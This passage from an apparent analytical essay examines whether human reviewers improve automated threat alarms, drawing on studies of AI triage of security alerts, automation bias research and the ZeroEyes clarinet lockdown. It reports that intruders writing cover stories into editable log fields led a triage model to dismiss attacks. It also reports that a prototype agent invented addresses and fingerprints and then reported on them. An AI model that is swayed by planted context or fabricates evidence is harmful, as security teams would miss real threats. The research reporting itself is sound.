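But never responding did only 99 units of harm. If the organisation would have rejected the detector without a reviewer, the weak check has made matters worse. Let q be the probability that it would have installed the detector anyway and responded to every flag. Without the reviewer, the expected harm is:

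q × 1,001 + (1 − q) × 99

This exceeds 306 when q is above about 23%. A weak check therefore helps if the organisation was fairly likely to use the detector anyway, and does harm if the organisation used it only because of the check. The careful reviewer in the same example reduced the harm to about 16 units, which is better than either alternative for any value of q.

The result also depends on how much harm a missed threat does. If it does 990 units of harm instead of 99, the total harm is 990 if no one ever responds, about 1,010 if someone responds to every flag, and about 359 with the weak reviewer. People who think a missed gun is that much worse than a false response should prefer even this reviewer to no alarm, provided that the detector finds 99% of threats, as the example assumes.

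Green would not accept this reply for every system. He argues that police use of facial recognition would be unjust even if the technology were more accurate, and that better oversight would make it harder to oppose. He sees the lack of an effective reviewer as a reason for governments to improve the algorithm or stop using it, not to let it run without human oversight.

Monitoring centres could measure how good their reviewers are by mixing pictures of real guns and harmless lookalikes in with ordinary flags. They could show the same pictures to some reviewers with the software's box around the object and to others without it, to measure how much the software's suggestion sways them. Estimating q is harder. Researchers could compare purchases by similar school districts when a vendor does and does not offer human review, and check whether officials cited the reviewers when they approved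 a detector with poor test results. Records of past false alarms would show whether organisations usually fixed the detector or only disciplined the operator.

Little of this evidence exists for school alarms, so the dispute is partly about who should have to produce it. Green would presume that human oversight does not work until the agency that wants to rely on it shows otherwise.

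## Can software obtain and use the context?

Human review is easiest to justify if people can use facts that software cannot. Its defenders can name many examples, such as a school's drill timetable or a customer's purchase of another company. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran many tests of whether AI can find and weigh evidence from outside an alert. Much of this work was in computer security, where most events leave a written record. The tests mainly involved language models, which can read logs and company policies as well as the alert, and agents, which are language models that can also run searches and choose what to look up next.

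The models did well when somebody had already picked out the relevant evidence, and much worse when they had to find it themselves.

### Evidence supplied and evidence sought

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell real threats from false alarms when given each alert with a recording of the network traffic behind it. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, including all 50 false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 real threats but mistook four false alarms for attacks. On a second, smaller set, Claude was right about four of five threats and 27 of 30 false alarms.

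*CT0* (2026) describes a test at the other extreme, in which a model had to rank alerts using little more than which detection rule had fired and roughly how often. The data were 1.59 million alerts from six computer networks, sorted into about 47,000 groups, and analysts were assumed to have time for a quarter of the groups. The model's ranking put only 6.0% of the attack-related groups in that quarter, while a random choice would have captured about 25%. Ranking the groups by the number of alerts alone captured 42.4%.

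Human analysts start with an alert and search for its context. Tsegai and colleagues reproduced this task by replaying four days of recorded activity from a company network. An agent received one alert and could search for related events, compare how often they occurred and look up which computer was involved. The researchers tested five common ways of organising the agent's work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The agents dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the alerts that came from attacks. The simplest method, a single pass with at most three searches, dismissed the fewest.

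Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. The single-pass agent dismissed 80.0% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 27.6% when at least one did. The other four methods dismissed at least 88% when their searches returned nothing. An empty result can mean either that nothing happened or that the agent searched for the wrong thing, and none of the five methods included a check for a wrong search. Some of the difference may come from the alerts, since a faint attack leaves fewer records to find.

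Asking an agent to review its own answer made its decisions less accurate. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong ones.

The researchers then built AIDA, the system of proposing, challenging and judging components described earlier. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts, and 94.8% of the alerts it escalated were real. In one case, an account had logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The proposing component classified this as an automated attack. The challenging component generated the objection that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and that no logins had failed or come from outside the network. The judging component correctly closed the alert.

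This is a large improvement with the same model and the same records, so much of the earlier failure came from how the agents searched and reviewed. However, the test required little knowledge of the particular company. Two types of alert, both about faulty requests to a web server, made up 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the 1,022 harmless ones. A rule that escalated those two types and closed everything else would have found 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have known that rule in advance, and on a website with many broken links it might send analysts too many false alarms. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from scans of the website.

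The agents also had no information about employees' roles, the purpose of each computer or approved maintenance. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some events remain ambiguous without this information, and suggest letting the agent search for it.

Sometimes the necessary record is missing. *SherAgent* (2026) examined more than 10,000 security alerts from company networks and cloud services, and attributed most failed AI investigations to lost data and difficulty reasoning about unstructured records. Better models may be able to reason about those records, but lost data would hamper a human analyst too, unless somebody remembers what happened.

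### What knowledge of the organisation adds

Researchers have started to give models facts about the organisation as well as its logs. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026) uses the term "organizational context gap" for the difference between what a company's systems record and what the company knows about them. It cites an earlier result in which explicit information about relationships raised agents' accuracy on identity questions by about 34% in relative terms, which would turn 50% into 67%. Connecting more data does not close the gap by itself, because the same fact often appears in several places, some more authoritative than others. A wiki page might list a server as retired while the asset list still shows it in use.

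Models also need information about what is normal on a particular network. According to *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), language models without that baseline misclassify routine activity as an attack. The paper proposes a system that retrieves a description of the network's normal activity before judging an event, and keeps notes on the case so it can connect evidence from different times.

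Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested how useful such information is in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The company had 200 employees and 35 log sources. The detection software could consult an on-call schedule, a device inventory and a register of approved software. Canale planted 26 types of attack and harmless events that resembled them, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to a fault.

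When Canale removed the asset inventory, two versions of the detection system produced 64% more false alarms but found almost as many attacks. The inventory therefore mainly helped the system recognise harmless events. This fits the interviews in which security analysts said they needed to know the customer to recognise a benign trigger.

A language model then reviewed each alert, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and information about the people and devices involved. It removed 90% of the false alarms it reviewed, but it also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. The model had the context but did not always weigh it correctly. Further training by trial and error made a smaller model worse. Across six training runs, it dismissed between 43% and 86% of alerts from attack types it had not seen, up from 36% before the training.

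Attackers could also supply false context. The model dismissed more attacks when an intruder wrote a cover story into a field that intruders can edit. For example, a comment might describe data theft as an approved backup. A human reviewer could believe the same comment, but could also call the person who supposedly approved the backup.

Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. A fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts to analysts, and the model could close the others only when it was highly confident. The complete system alerted analysts to 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new simulated worlds, the system found 57% of attacks, and the model dismissed four attacks. The system detected only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used for tuning.

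These conditions were favourable because the simulated company recorded everything and its lists of people and devices were complete. Canale calls the positive results best cases. The real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory came from a single source and had no such lists. On those records, the systems found the planted attackers only once within a limit of ten false alarms a day.

### Software that learns from analysts

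Evidence from working security centres is scarcer. Ndichu and colleagues recommend training a filter on earlier alerts and testing it on later ones, so that information from the future cannot inflate its results. For generative AI, they want studies with human participants to measure invented facts and time saved.

AACT, the alert-closing system mentioned earlier, has a measured error rate from deployment. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) report in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* that it reduced the alerts shown to analysts in a real security centre by 61% over six months, with a false negative rate of 1.36% over millions of alerts. That rate is below the 2% limit on missed threats that Ndichu and colleagues describe as typical of working systems.

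Because AACT learns from analysts' decisions, its own decisions can reflect context it never receives. If analysts always close the alerts from one server because they know it runs the nightly backup, the software can learn to close them without any information about what the server does. If the company later uses the server for something else, the software could keep closing its alerts, even when they point to a real attack.

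Singh and colleagues developed ContextBuddy, an assistant that learns which information analysts request rather than which decisions they make. They tested it on 16,000 events from each of two public collections of network traffic, using programs in place of human analysts. The assistant's suggestions raised the programs' F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, by 2.5% on one collection and 9% on the other. They also reduced missed attacks by 1.5% and 10%, while false alarms stayed below 1%.

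The 13 non-experts in the later trial gained more, perhaps because they had more to learn. They did best when ContextBuddy made all its suggestions at once, and had mixed results when they took turns with it. ContextBuddy showed them the evidence for and against each type of attack without telling them which answer to choose, which should reduce the temptation to copy it.

However, ContextBuddy could suggest only details of the flagged connection itself, so the experiments did not test whether software can find facts outside the record.

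Analysts have never written down some of the most useful facts. In *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) propose treating a language model as an apprentice that learns this knowledge on the job. Analysts would investigate alerts with the model and correct its work. Researchers working alongside them would note any assumptions the analysts leave unspoken, and the corrections and notes would become training material.

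Researchers tested part of the idea by taking jobs as junior analysts in a university's security centre and building an agent to help with alert tickets. The agent could search the centre's logs and VirusTotal, a service that collects information about malicious files and websites. It found relevant information about threats for eight of ten real tickets, but produced invented or irrelevant evidence for the other two. It sometimes made up an internet address or file fingerprint, looked it up, and wrote an incorrect report about the result.

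Ten tickets are too few to measure an error rate, since eight successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The prototype also doesn't yet learn from analysts' corrections. It gave some alerts low priority because they resembled harmless network scans, which Albanese and colleagues see as an early sign of unwritten knowledge. But a language model could recognise such scans from its general training, so the case study is weak evidence that software can learn what only the staff of one centre know.

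### Surveillance video

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. A monitoring centre could use one to check a flagged clip or explain what it shows, and could include written context in the request, such as a note that cadets drill on the field with replica rifles every Thursday.

Some video tests leave this context out. With the basic prompt in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026), the model must answer 1 if a video shows any deviant, abnormal or criminal behaviour, and 0 otherwise. The prompt doesn't include the place, the time or any information about the people involved. Neither a model nor a person could use it to tell the Thursday drill from an emergency on a Tuesday, so the score would depend on which answer the test makers had chosen.

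*Thinking with Cameras* (2026) describes a collection of 14,133 surveillance videos for training vision-language models. Its makers removed clips with badly obstructed views or ambiguous descriptions of the event. This is sensible for training, because a model learns little from a clip that nobody can label, but a monitoring centre cannot discard its ambiguous clips, and context matters most for those. An AI model also drafted the labels, and people then verified them. If those people tended to accept the drafts, a similar model could score well by making the same mistakes.

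A good score on tests like these would show that a model can recognise visible events such as a fight, but not that it can tell a burglar from a locksmith. Researchers could test the second ability by pairing one clip with two sets of facts. If the clip shows a man forcing a lock, a model that uses context should dismiss the clip when the tenant has booked a locksmith for that hour, and escalate it when the tenant is away and has booked nobody.

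Results from company computer networks may not carry over to cameras. Even software that makes good use of an employee's account, job title and login history may have little information about a stranger in a car park, who has no such records.

### Two limits on the scores

Many tests use the analyst's original decision as the correct answer. If analysts misclassified 50 of 1,000 past alerts, software that judged every alert correctly would score 95%, while software that copied every analyst decision would score 100%. Such a test measures agreement with analysts, so it cannot show that software is better than they are. AACT's error rate has the same limitation if analysts' decisions served as the standard, because an attack that both AACT and the analysts dismissed would not count as a miss.

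Planted attacks avoid this problem. Tsegai and colleagues and Canale knew which events belonged to an attack without relying on an analyst's judgment. But such a test covers only the attacks its designers included.

An agent tested on *SIR-Bench* found 97.1% of real incidents. This is higher than the 85–90% given earlier for experienced analysts, but the comparison needs care because the analysts' figure does not come from the 794 cases the agent investigated. The agent also accepted 85 of the 319 false alarms as real, which is within the range given for people.

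The other limit is the base rate, since real threats make up a far larger share of test sets than of an ordinary queue of alerts. The last column of the table shows what would happen if each system kept its hit rate and false-alarm rate but only one alert in 1,000 were real.

| Test and system | Share of real threats in the test | Hit rate | Harmless alerts escalated | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
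|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 100% | 8% | 93% | 1.2% |
| *SIR-Bench*, investigating agent | 60% | 97.1% | 26.6% | 84% | 0.4% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA | 18% | 96.9% | 1.2% | 95% | 7.6% |

A perfect result on a small test provides little evidence about rare threats. GPT-5 made no errors on 50 harmless alerts, but by the rule used earlier for audits, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. At a centre with 24,000 alerts a day, a 6% rate would produce about 1,440 false escalations.

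Even so, AIDA's 7.6% would be a great improvement on a queue in which 0.1% of alerts are real. Canale reports the share of attacks found within a fixed number of false alarms, which is easier to compare with an analyst's daily workload. Simple detection rules found 73% of the simulated attacks if analysts could tolerate 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% if they could tolerate 100.

### Which facts software can have

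The dispute about context covers facts that differ greatly in how easy they are to obtain.

| Availability | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Software can receive it now | Work schedules, access records, lists of devices and their owners | Records can be incomplete, out of date or contradictory |
| Software could receive it at a cost to privacy | Disciplinary or medical records, a planned dismissal, private messages | More people and systems would hold sensitive information |
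| Nobody has it when the alarm goes off | A stranger's intention, an event that nobody has recorded | Somebody has to observe for longer or ask |

Canale's simulation suggests that software can use the facts in the first row to reduce false alarms if somebody keeps the lists accurate.

The second row involves a privacy choice that better AI will not remove. An organisation can reduce the privacy risk by running the model on its own computers instead of sending records to an outside company. Albanese and colleagues did this at the university, but they note that it limits the model's size and requires more equipment. Many organisations would also withhold these records from a human reviewer at an outside monitoring centre, so the restriction does not necessarily favour people over software.

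The facts in the third row give a remote reviewer no advantage. A guard on the spot can talk to the stranger, as can anyone speaking through a loudspeaker on the camera. Software could ask a question too, but people may answer a machine differently than they would answer a guard.

### A trial on live flags

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by running the fair test described earlier on live flags, giving software and reviewers the same records. Each side would rate every flag without access to the other's ratings. A random half of the flags would come with the schedules, access records and asset lists, and the other half would come without them. Comparing the halves would show how much the records help each side. During the trial, the organisation would escalate any flag that either side rated dangerous, so that testing the software did not cause extra misses.

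Investigators who knew neither the reviewers' answer nor the software's would later establish what had happened. They would also audit a random sample of the flags that both had closed. If reviewers could phone the customer, the software should be able to send the same questions, and the trial should record how long each took to get a reply.

Such a trial is hard to run in one place because threats are rare. Reliably distinguishing a 90% hit rate from a 95% hit rate would take several hundred separate attacks, but the Illinois supercomputing centre had 11 successful attacks among 115 million alerts. Many organisations would therefore have to pool their results, or plant staged attacks among the live flags. The real flags would still give a good measure of false alarms.

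If human reviewers did better than software even when both had the same records, that would support the claim that people judge context better. If they did equally well, the case for having a person judge that type of alarm would depend on the claim that only a person should have the authority to send force against someone.

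## Do reviewers catch the software's errors?

A reviewer who has the right records may still misjudge the flag. Psychologists have studied how people react to unreliable alarms since the 1980s. In laboratory experiments, people catch most false alarms if they have information to check and time to check it. They do worse when they are busy or when a machine has already suggested an answer. There is much less evidence from working alarm systems, because the companies that run them publish few of the necessary figures.

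### The detector and the reviewer as one system

In cockpits and power-plant control rooms, as in alarm centres, a machine raises an alert and a person confirms or rejects it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the machine and the person as two imperfect detectors whose errors partly overlap. Sorkin and Woods showed that the pair does not perform best at the setting designers usually choose, which gives the machine alone the best balance of hits and false alarms. This is because the pair's results also depend on how the person uses the alerts and how much other work they have.

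A made-up example shows why. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 events are real threats, that a missed threat does 20 units of harm, and that a false response does 1. At its strict setting, the detector flags 80 of the threats and 100 harmless events. At its sensitive setting, it flags 95 threats and 1,000 harmless events. A careful reviewer confirms 95% of the flagged threats and 1% of the flagged harmless events. The table gives the total harm, excluding the reviewer's time.

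| Who handles the flags | Strict setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Software responds to every flag | 500 | 1,100 |
| A careful reviewer checks every flag | 481 | 205 |
| A reviewer who is careful with a short queue but confirms only 60% of real threats in a long one | 481 | 870 |

The strict setting is better when the software acts alone, but a careful reviewer makes the sensitive setting better by cancelling nearly all the extra false alarms. However, the sensitive setting also produces 1,095 flags instead of 180. If the longer queue makes the reviewer confirm fewer than about 80% of real threats, the strict setting is still better.

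A company that tests its detector without reviewers may therefore choose the wrong setting. When school officials in Utica made their Evolv scanners more sensitive, the scanners produced many more false alarms, and the benefit to students depended on how carefully staff could still search.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) describes two ways people can depend on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm goes off, and reliance means taking no extra precautions while it is silent. A reviewer who confirms a flag because the software raised it is complying. A guard who stops watching the school entrance, trusting the cameras to spot any gun, is relying on the system.

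False alarms tend to reduce compliance, and misses tend to reduce reliance, though some experiments have found that false alarms reduce both. Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance came from an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which people used a warning system's information poorly whether or not it was valid.

Human review can correct too much compliance but not too much reliance, because reviewers see only flagged footage.

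*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how often 138 undergraduates responded to alarms. The students worked on a demanding coordination task while cockpit alarms sounded and coloured lights showed how urgent each alarm was. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly three quarters of the alarms when three quarters were true. The other 10% answered either all the alarms or none.

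Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true makes decisions less accurate if people cannot tell which alarms are true. When 75% are true, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and ignores a quarter of the real threats. When 25% are true, matching means ignoring three quarters of the real threats, which could be disastrous if a miss does far more harm than a false response.

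Some aids are so unreliable that people would do better without them. A 2007 review of 20 studies by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon put the threshold at about 70% reliability. Reliability here means how often the aid is right overall, not how often its alarms are right, so the figure is easy to misapply to rare threats.

### When people can check an alarm

Reviewers have at least a picture or a log to examine, so the students in the 1995 experiment are a poor model for them if those students had no way to investigate an alarm. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 students, that tested how much difference it makes to be able to investigate an alarm.

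The students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. The system detected 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a group's alarms were correct. The students knew these figures, and they lost as much for a wrong decision as they earned for a right one.

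In the first experiment, the students could not check the alarms. By the second half, the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while the groups whose alarms were true 70% and 90% of the time responded to almost all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. With equal penalties, ignoring the alarms was a sensible way to maximise correct decisions, but it meant ignoring the real faults.

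In the second experiment, students could open an image that showed whether the container was really faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders. This time, nobody in the two groups with the lowest precision ignored nearly all the alarms. The students checked most of them, even when nine out of ten were false.

The students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when 10% of the alarms were real, but on 82% when 70% were real and 87% when 90% were. At the two higher rates, they had started to act on many alarms without checking them, because most were real. If alarm reviewers behave the same way, they may review a better detector's alarms less carefully. A false alarm could then be more likely to get past them when false alarms are rare than when they are common.

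Checking also took time from other work. Students in the three groups with precision of 50% or less completed an average of about 61 orders, compared with 75 when they had no way to check.

Manzey and colleagues then made checking harder. When a check took about 14 seconds instead of eight, students checked only slightly less often. Adding a third task had a larger effect. With the third task, students in the 10% group ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Students in the 70% group acted on most alarms without checking. A busy monitoring centre may therefore lose much of the benefit of good pictures and logs, even if each flag is quick to examine.

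These results probably overstate how well reviewers would do in practice. The image in the experiment always showed the right answer, whereas a blurred picture of a dark object may not. Each block of trials lasted about 13 minutes, much shorter than a night shift. A precision of 10% is also high for network alerts.

Manzey and colleagues conclude that a person adds little when most alarms are real and nobody can check them, because people will act on nearly all of them anyway. In that case, an organisation might as well make the response automatic. A school employee who receives the words "gun detected" without a picture is in this position.

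### When the software suggests a wrong answer

A wrong suggestion can mislead reviewers even when the evidence is on the screen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists examined mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

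These radiologists had the image in front of them, as the students in the chemical plant did. Their results probably differed because a mammogram needs interpretation, so a suggestion can influence the reader. Judging a boxed object in a dim corridor seems closer to reading a mammogram than to checking the plant, where the answer was clear. But the radiologists also had to choose among diagnoses, so their error rates are a poor guide to how much a suggestion would affect a reviewer who only has to recognise a gun.

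The same source cites a study of recruiters that supports the worry about better detectors. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

People also reject good advice, as Green's examples from the courts showed. A centre that measured only how often reviewers agreed with its software would miss this problem, because whether reviewers should agree depends on whether the flag is real.

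### Whether people and AI do better together

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI to estimate an average effect. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, a g of about 0.5 is medium.

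On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone (g = −0.23).

The average covers two situations with opposite results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that combinations did worse on decisions but better on tasks such as writing. It also reports that the 2022–23 experiments showed no clear loss or gain overall, so the problem could have been disappearing as AI improved.

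The newer evidence does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. By October 2026, their AI agents had found 420 papers and extracted 1,955 results from them. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

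The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated review, so some of the data may be wrong. The individual results vary widely, and an average across essays, diagnoses and computer code cannot predict what will happen in one monitoring centre. The update excludes simple classifiers, so it offers little direct evidence about software that only recognises guns.

Most alarm systems could not realistically rely on a person working alone, so the useful comparison is between software that responds to its own flags and software whose flags go to a reviewer first. The 2024 results suggest that review helps if people are better than the software at judging the flagged events. That seems likely for a picture of a clarinet but is less certain for network alerts. In separate tests, GPT-5 scored higher than the employees studied by Moosmann and colleagues, although the tests used different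 alerts.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Alarm triage is often divided this way, with software closing the obvious cases and people judging the rest. But the finding is exploratory, and the experiments with divided tasks may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Combining a reviewer's judgments with those of a second piece of software can give worse results than using the better of the two alone. Suppose the reviewer judges 90% of flags correctly and the software 80%. If the final answer is the shared one when they agree and a coin toss when they disagree, it will be right 85% of the time, the average of the two. To beat the reviewer, the combination needs some way of telling which is more likely to be right when they disagree.

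Confidence can help reviewers catch the software's errors if people and software are less sure when they are wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, studied rules that combine two judges' answers and confidence. In their model, no such rule can beat the better judge if the judges' errors are too strongly correlated, because both are often close to guessing when they disagree. For two equally accurate judges who do little better than chance, the limit is a correlation of about 0.5, roughly equal to their accuracy.

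The correlations between people and AI models given earlier, 0.26 to 0.41, are below that limit. However, the limit is a rough approximation that holds only when accuracy is near chance, and reviewers should be far more accurate than that. The theory also leaves out discussion that leads the judges to a new answer, such as when an analyst and an AI search the logs together. In practice, a centre should record the reviewer's confidence, because a screen with only "dispatch" and "reject" buttons doesn't show whether the reviewer was certain or nearly guessing.

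### Showing analysts how confident the software is

Security software often shows a confidence score beside each alert, and analysts may misread it. They might ignore an alert with a 20% chance of being an attack because 20% sounds low, even though missing an attack could do ten times as much harm as investigating a false alarm.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, studied this problem with simulated analysts rather than people. Each simulated analyst applied a fixed rule to scores from one of two classifiers to decide which alerts to escalate. The alerts came from a public network traffic dataset.

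The baseline analyst escalated alerts scoring at least 50%. The "misaligned" analyst, representing someone who trusts raw confidence scores too much, required 70%. The "aligned" analyst used scores that the researchers had corrected to match real frequencies, and escalated anything above 9.1%. The threshold rule for acting on a flag gives this cut-off when a miss is ten times as harmful as a false escalation.

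| Classifier | Simulated analyst | Missed attacks | False escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that misaligned confidence displays substantially increase missed attacks, but their figures support this for only one classifier. Misses rose by 37% with logistic regression but by less than half a per cent with the random forest. With the random forest, total cost also fell slightly because there were fewer false escalations.

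The large improvement in the aligned condition also comes mostly from the lower cut-off. An analyst who escalates more alerts will miss fewer attacks, whatever the screen looks like. The researchers added a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, but it could not have changed any decision, because it applied to corrected scores between 45% and 55%, which were already above the 9.1% cut-off for escalation.

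The study therefore clearly shows how much the cut-off matters, but it doesn't show how analysts react to confidence scores. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed an experiment that could show this. It would give 25 graduate students and 15 security practitioners the same alerts with different displays, and record their decisions and how long they took.

### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

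On 9 December 2025 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1312*), ZeroEyes software flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. A company reviewer confirmed the flag and sent it on. The Washington Post reported that the alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon held "in the position of a shouldered rifle".

The school went into lockdown, and police arrived within minutes. An officer searched classrooms but didn't find the man or hear any disturbance. Dispatchers then told him that, on closer review of the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. He went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy with a clarinet. The boy was wearing a military costume to dress as a character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. He told the officer that he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet,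 and the police took no further action.

Alaimo, the ZeroEyes co-founder, defended the alert, telling the newspaper, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He said the student appeared to be aiming the clarinet at a door like a gunman about to attack, and that it was better to send the police than not. The school district declined to comment. In a letter to parents, the principal said there had been no threat and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school.

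Alaimo conflates whether the reviewer identified the object correctly with whether calling the police was the right decision. The reviewer mistook a clarinet for a suspected weapon. Calling the police may still have been right given what the reviewer knew, if missing a gunman is far worse than a false response. But if the company counts an alert as correct whenever the object looked enough like a gun, it cannot tell from its records how often its reviewers misidentify objects.

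The image probably contained enough detail to raise doubt, since someone who looked at it more closely saw that it might show an instrument. A reviewer who knew about the dress-up day would have had another reason to look again. The word "suspected" in the alert indicated some uncertainty, but the officer could not tell from it whether the chance of a real rifle was 2% or 90%.

ZeroEyes also wrongly reported a person with a rifle in 2023, which led a high school in Clute, Texas, to lock down. Such cases show that false flags can get past trained reviewers, but not how often, because the false flags that reviewers cancel don't make the news.

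### What ZeroEyes' figures leave out

A ZeroEyes executive told the Las Vegas television station KTNV that the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts nationwide so far that calendar year. More than 160 of them had led police to apprehend someone, though not always to make an arrest.

An apprehension is a poor test of whether the reviewer was right. Police may not apprehend anyone after a correct alert if the person with the gun is a guard or has already left. They may also detain someone who turns out to be holding a toy. The 160 apprehensions from 4,000 alerts therefore don't show that only 4% of the alerts were real.

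Not every alert is a call to the police, either. A security team member at a Las Vegas school that had recently installed the software said there had been "no real activations", but that the school still received notifications about anything somewhat suspicious. If the 4,000 alerts include notifications like these, many may have accurately reported something the reviewer never claimed was a threat.

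The totals also leave out the flags that reviewers rejected, so they cannot show how many of the software's errors people caught. A total of 4,000 could remain after reviewers rejected 396,000 of 400,000 flags, or after they rejected 1,000 of 5,000. Review would have removed far more false alarms in the first case. Even the number of rejected flags would not show how many of them were real guns, or how many guns the software never flagged.

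ZeroEyes also told The Washington Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. That figure is closer to a count of correct alerts, but it comes with no explanation of how the company determined that each object was a weapon, and it covers a different period from the 4,000 alerts.

Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* reports that the school district pays $250,000 for its subscription but would not say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat. The district called the system an effective deterrent but gave no figures for confirmed threats.

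### Gunshot detection after human review

Cities have published more about gunshot detection, which uses a similar division of labour. In the ShotSpotter system, made by the US company SoundThinking, microphones on buildings and lampposts pick up loud bangs. Software estimates where each sound came from by comparing when it reached each microphone, and classifies it as a gunshot or something else. A company reviewer then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Fireworks and backfiring cars are the obvious sources of false alarms.

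Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 that the company had classed as probable gunshots. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them. Chicago stopped using the system in 2024.

In a newer audit, New York City's comptroller reported in 2024 that police had confirmed shootings after 8% to 20% of alerts in the months it sampled from 2022 and 2023. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 shootings, decided that 47 alerts were unfounded, and could not establish what had happened in the other 771.

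Some of the 87% of June alerts that were not confirmed as gunshots may have been real, because a shot can leave no witness, no victim and no cartridge case that an officer can find in the dark. Precision after human review was between 13%, if none of the 771 unresolved alerts was a gunshot, and 95%, if all of them were. The company has advertised an accuracy of 97%, but that figure relies on police departments to report its mistakes, and an officer on an empty street often cannot tell whether an alert was a mistake.

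When police find nothing, they may not be able to tell a mistaken alert from an unresolved one. A city deciding whether to pay for the system can reasonably count both as wasted visits, but it would need to know what made the sound to judge the reviewers.

The audits also do not measure how much the reviewers contributed. Raising the share of real detections to 13% would be a large improvement if only 1% of the software's detections were real, but a negligible one if 12% were. To measure this, auditors would need the recordings that reviewers rejected as well as those they passed to the police.

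### Test alarms and overturn rates

Monitoring centres could add the test pictures proposed earlier, of guns and harmless lookalikes, to the live queue. Airports already test screeners this way, using X-ray machines that insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. Reviewers would know that the centre ran such tests but not which flags were tests. If a reviewer confirmed a test picture as a gun, the system would stop the alert before it reached a school or the police.

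If reviewers confirmed 95 of 100 planted guns, their true hit rate would probably be between 89% and 98%. A small office that planted one gun a week would need about two years to collect 100 results. A company that reviews flags for hundreds of schools could collect them much faster.

Tests must make up a small share of the queue, because reviewers who see a planted gun every hour may become more alert than usual. The students in the chemical plant changed how often they checked alarms depending on how many were real, so the company should also compare results from quiet and busy shifts.

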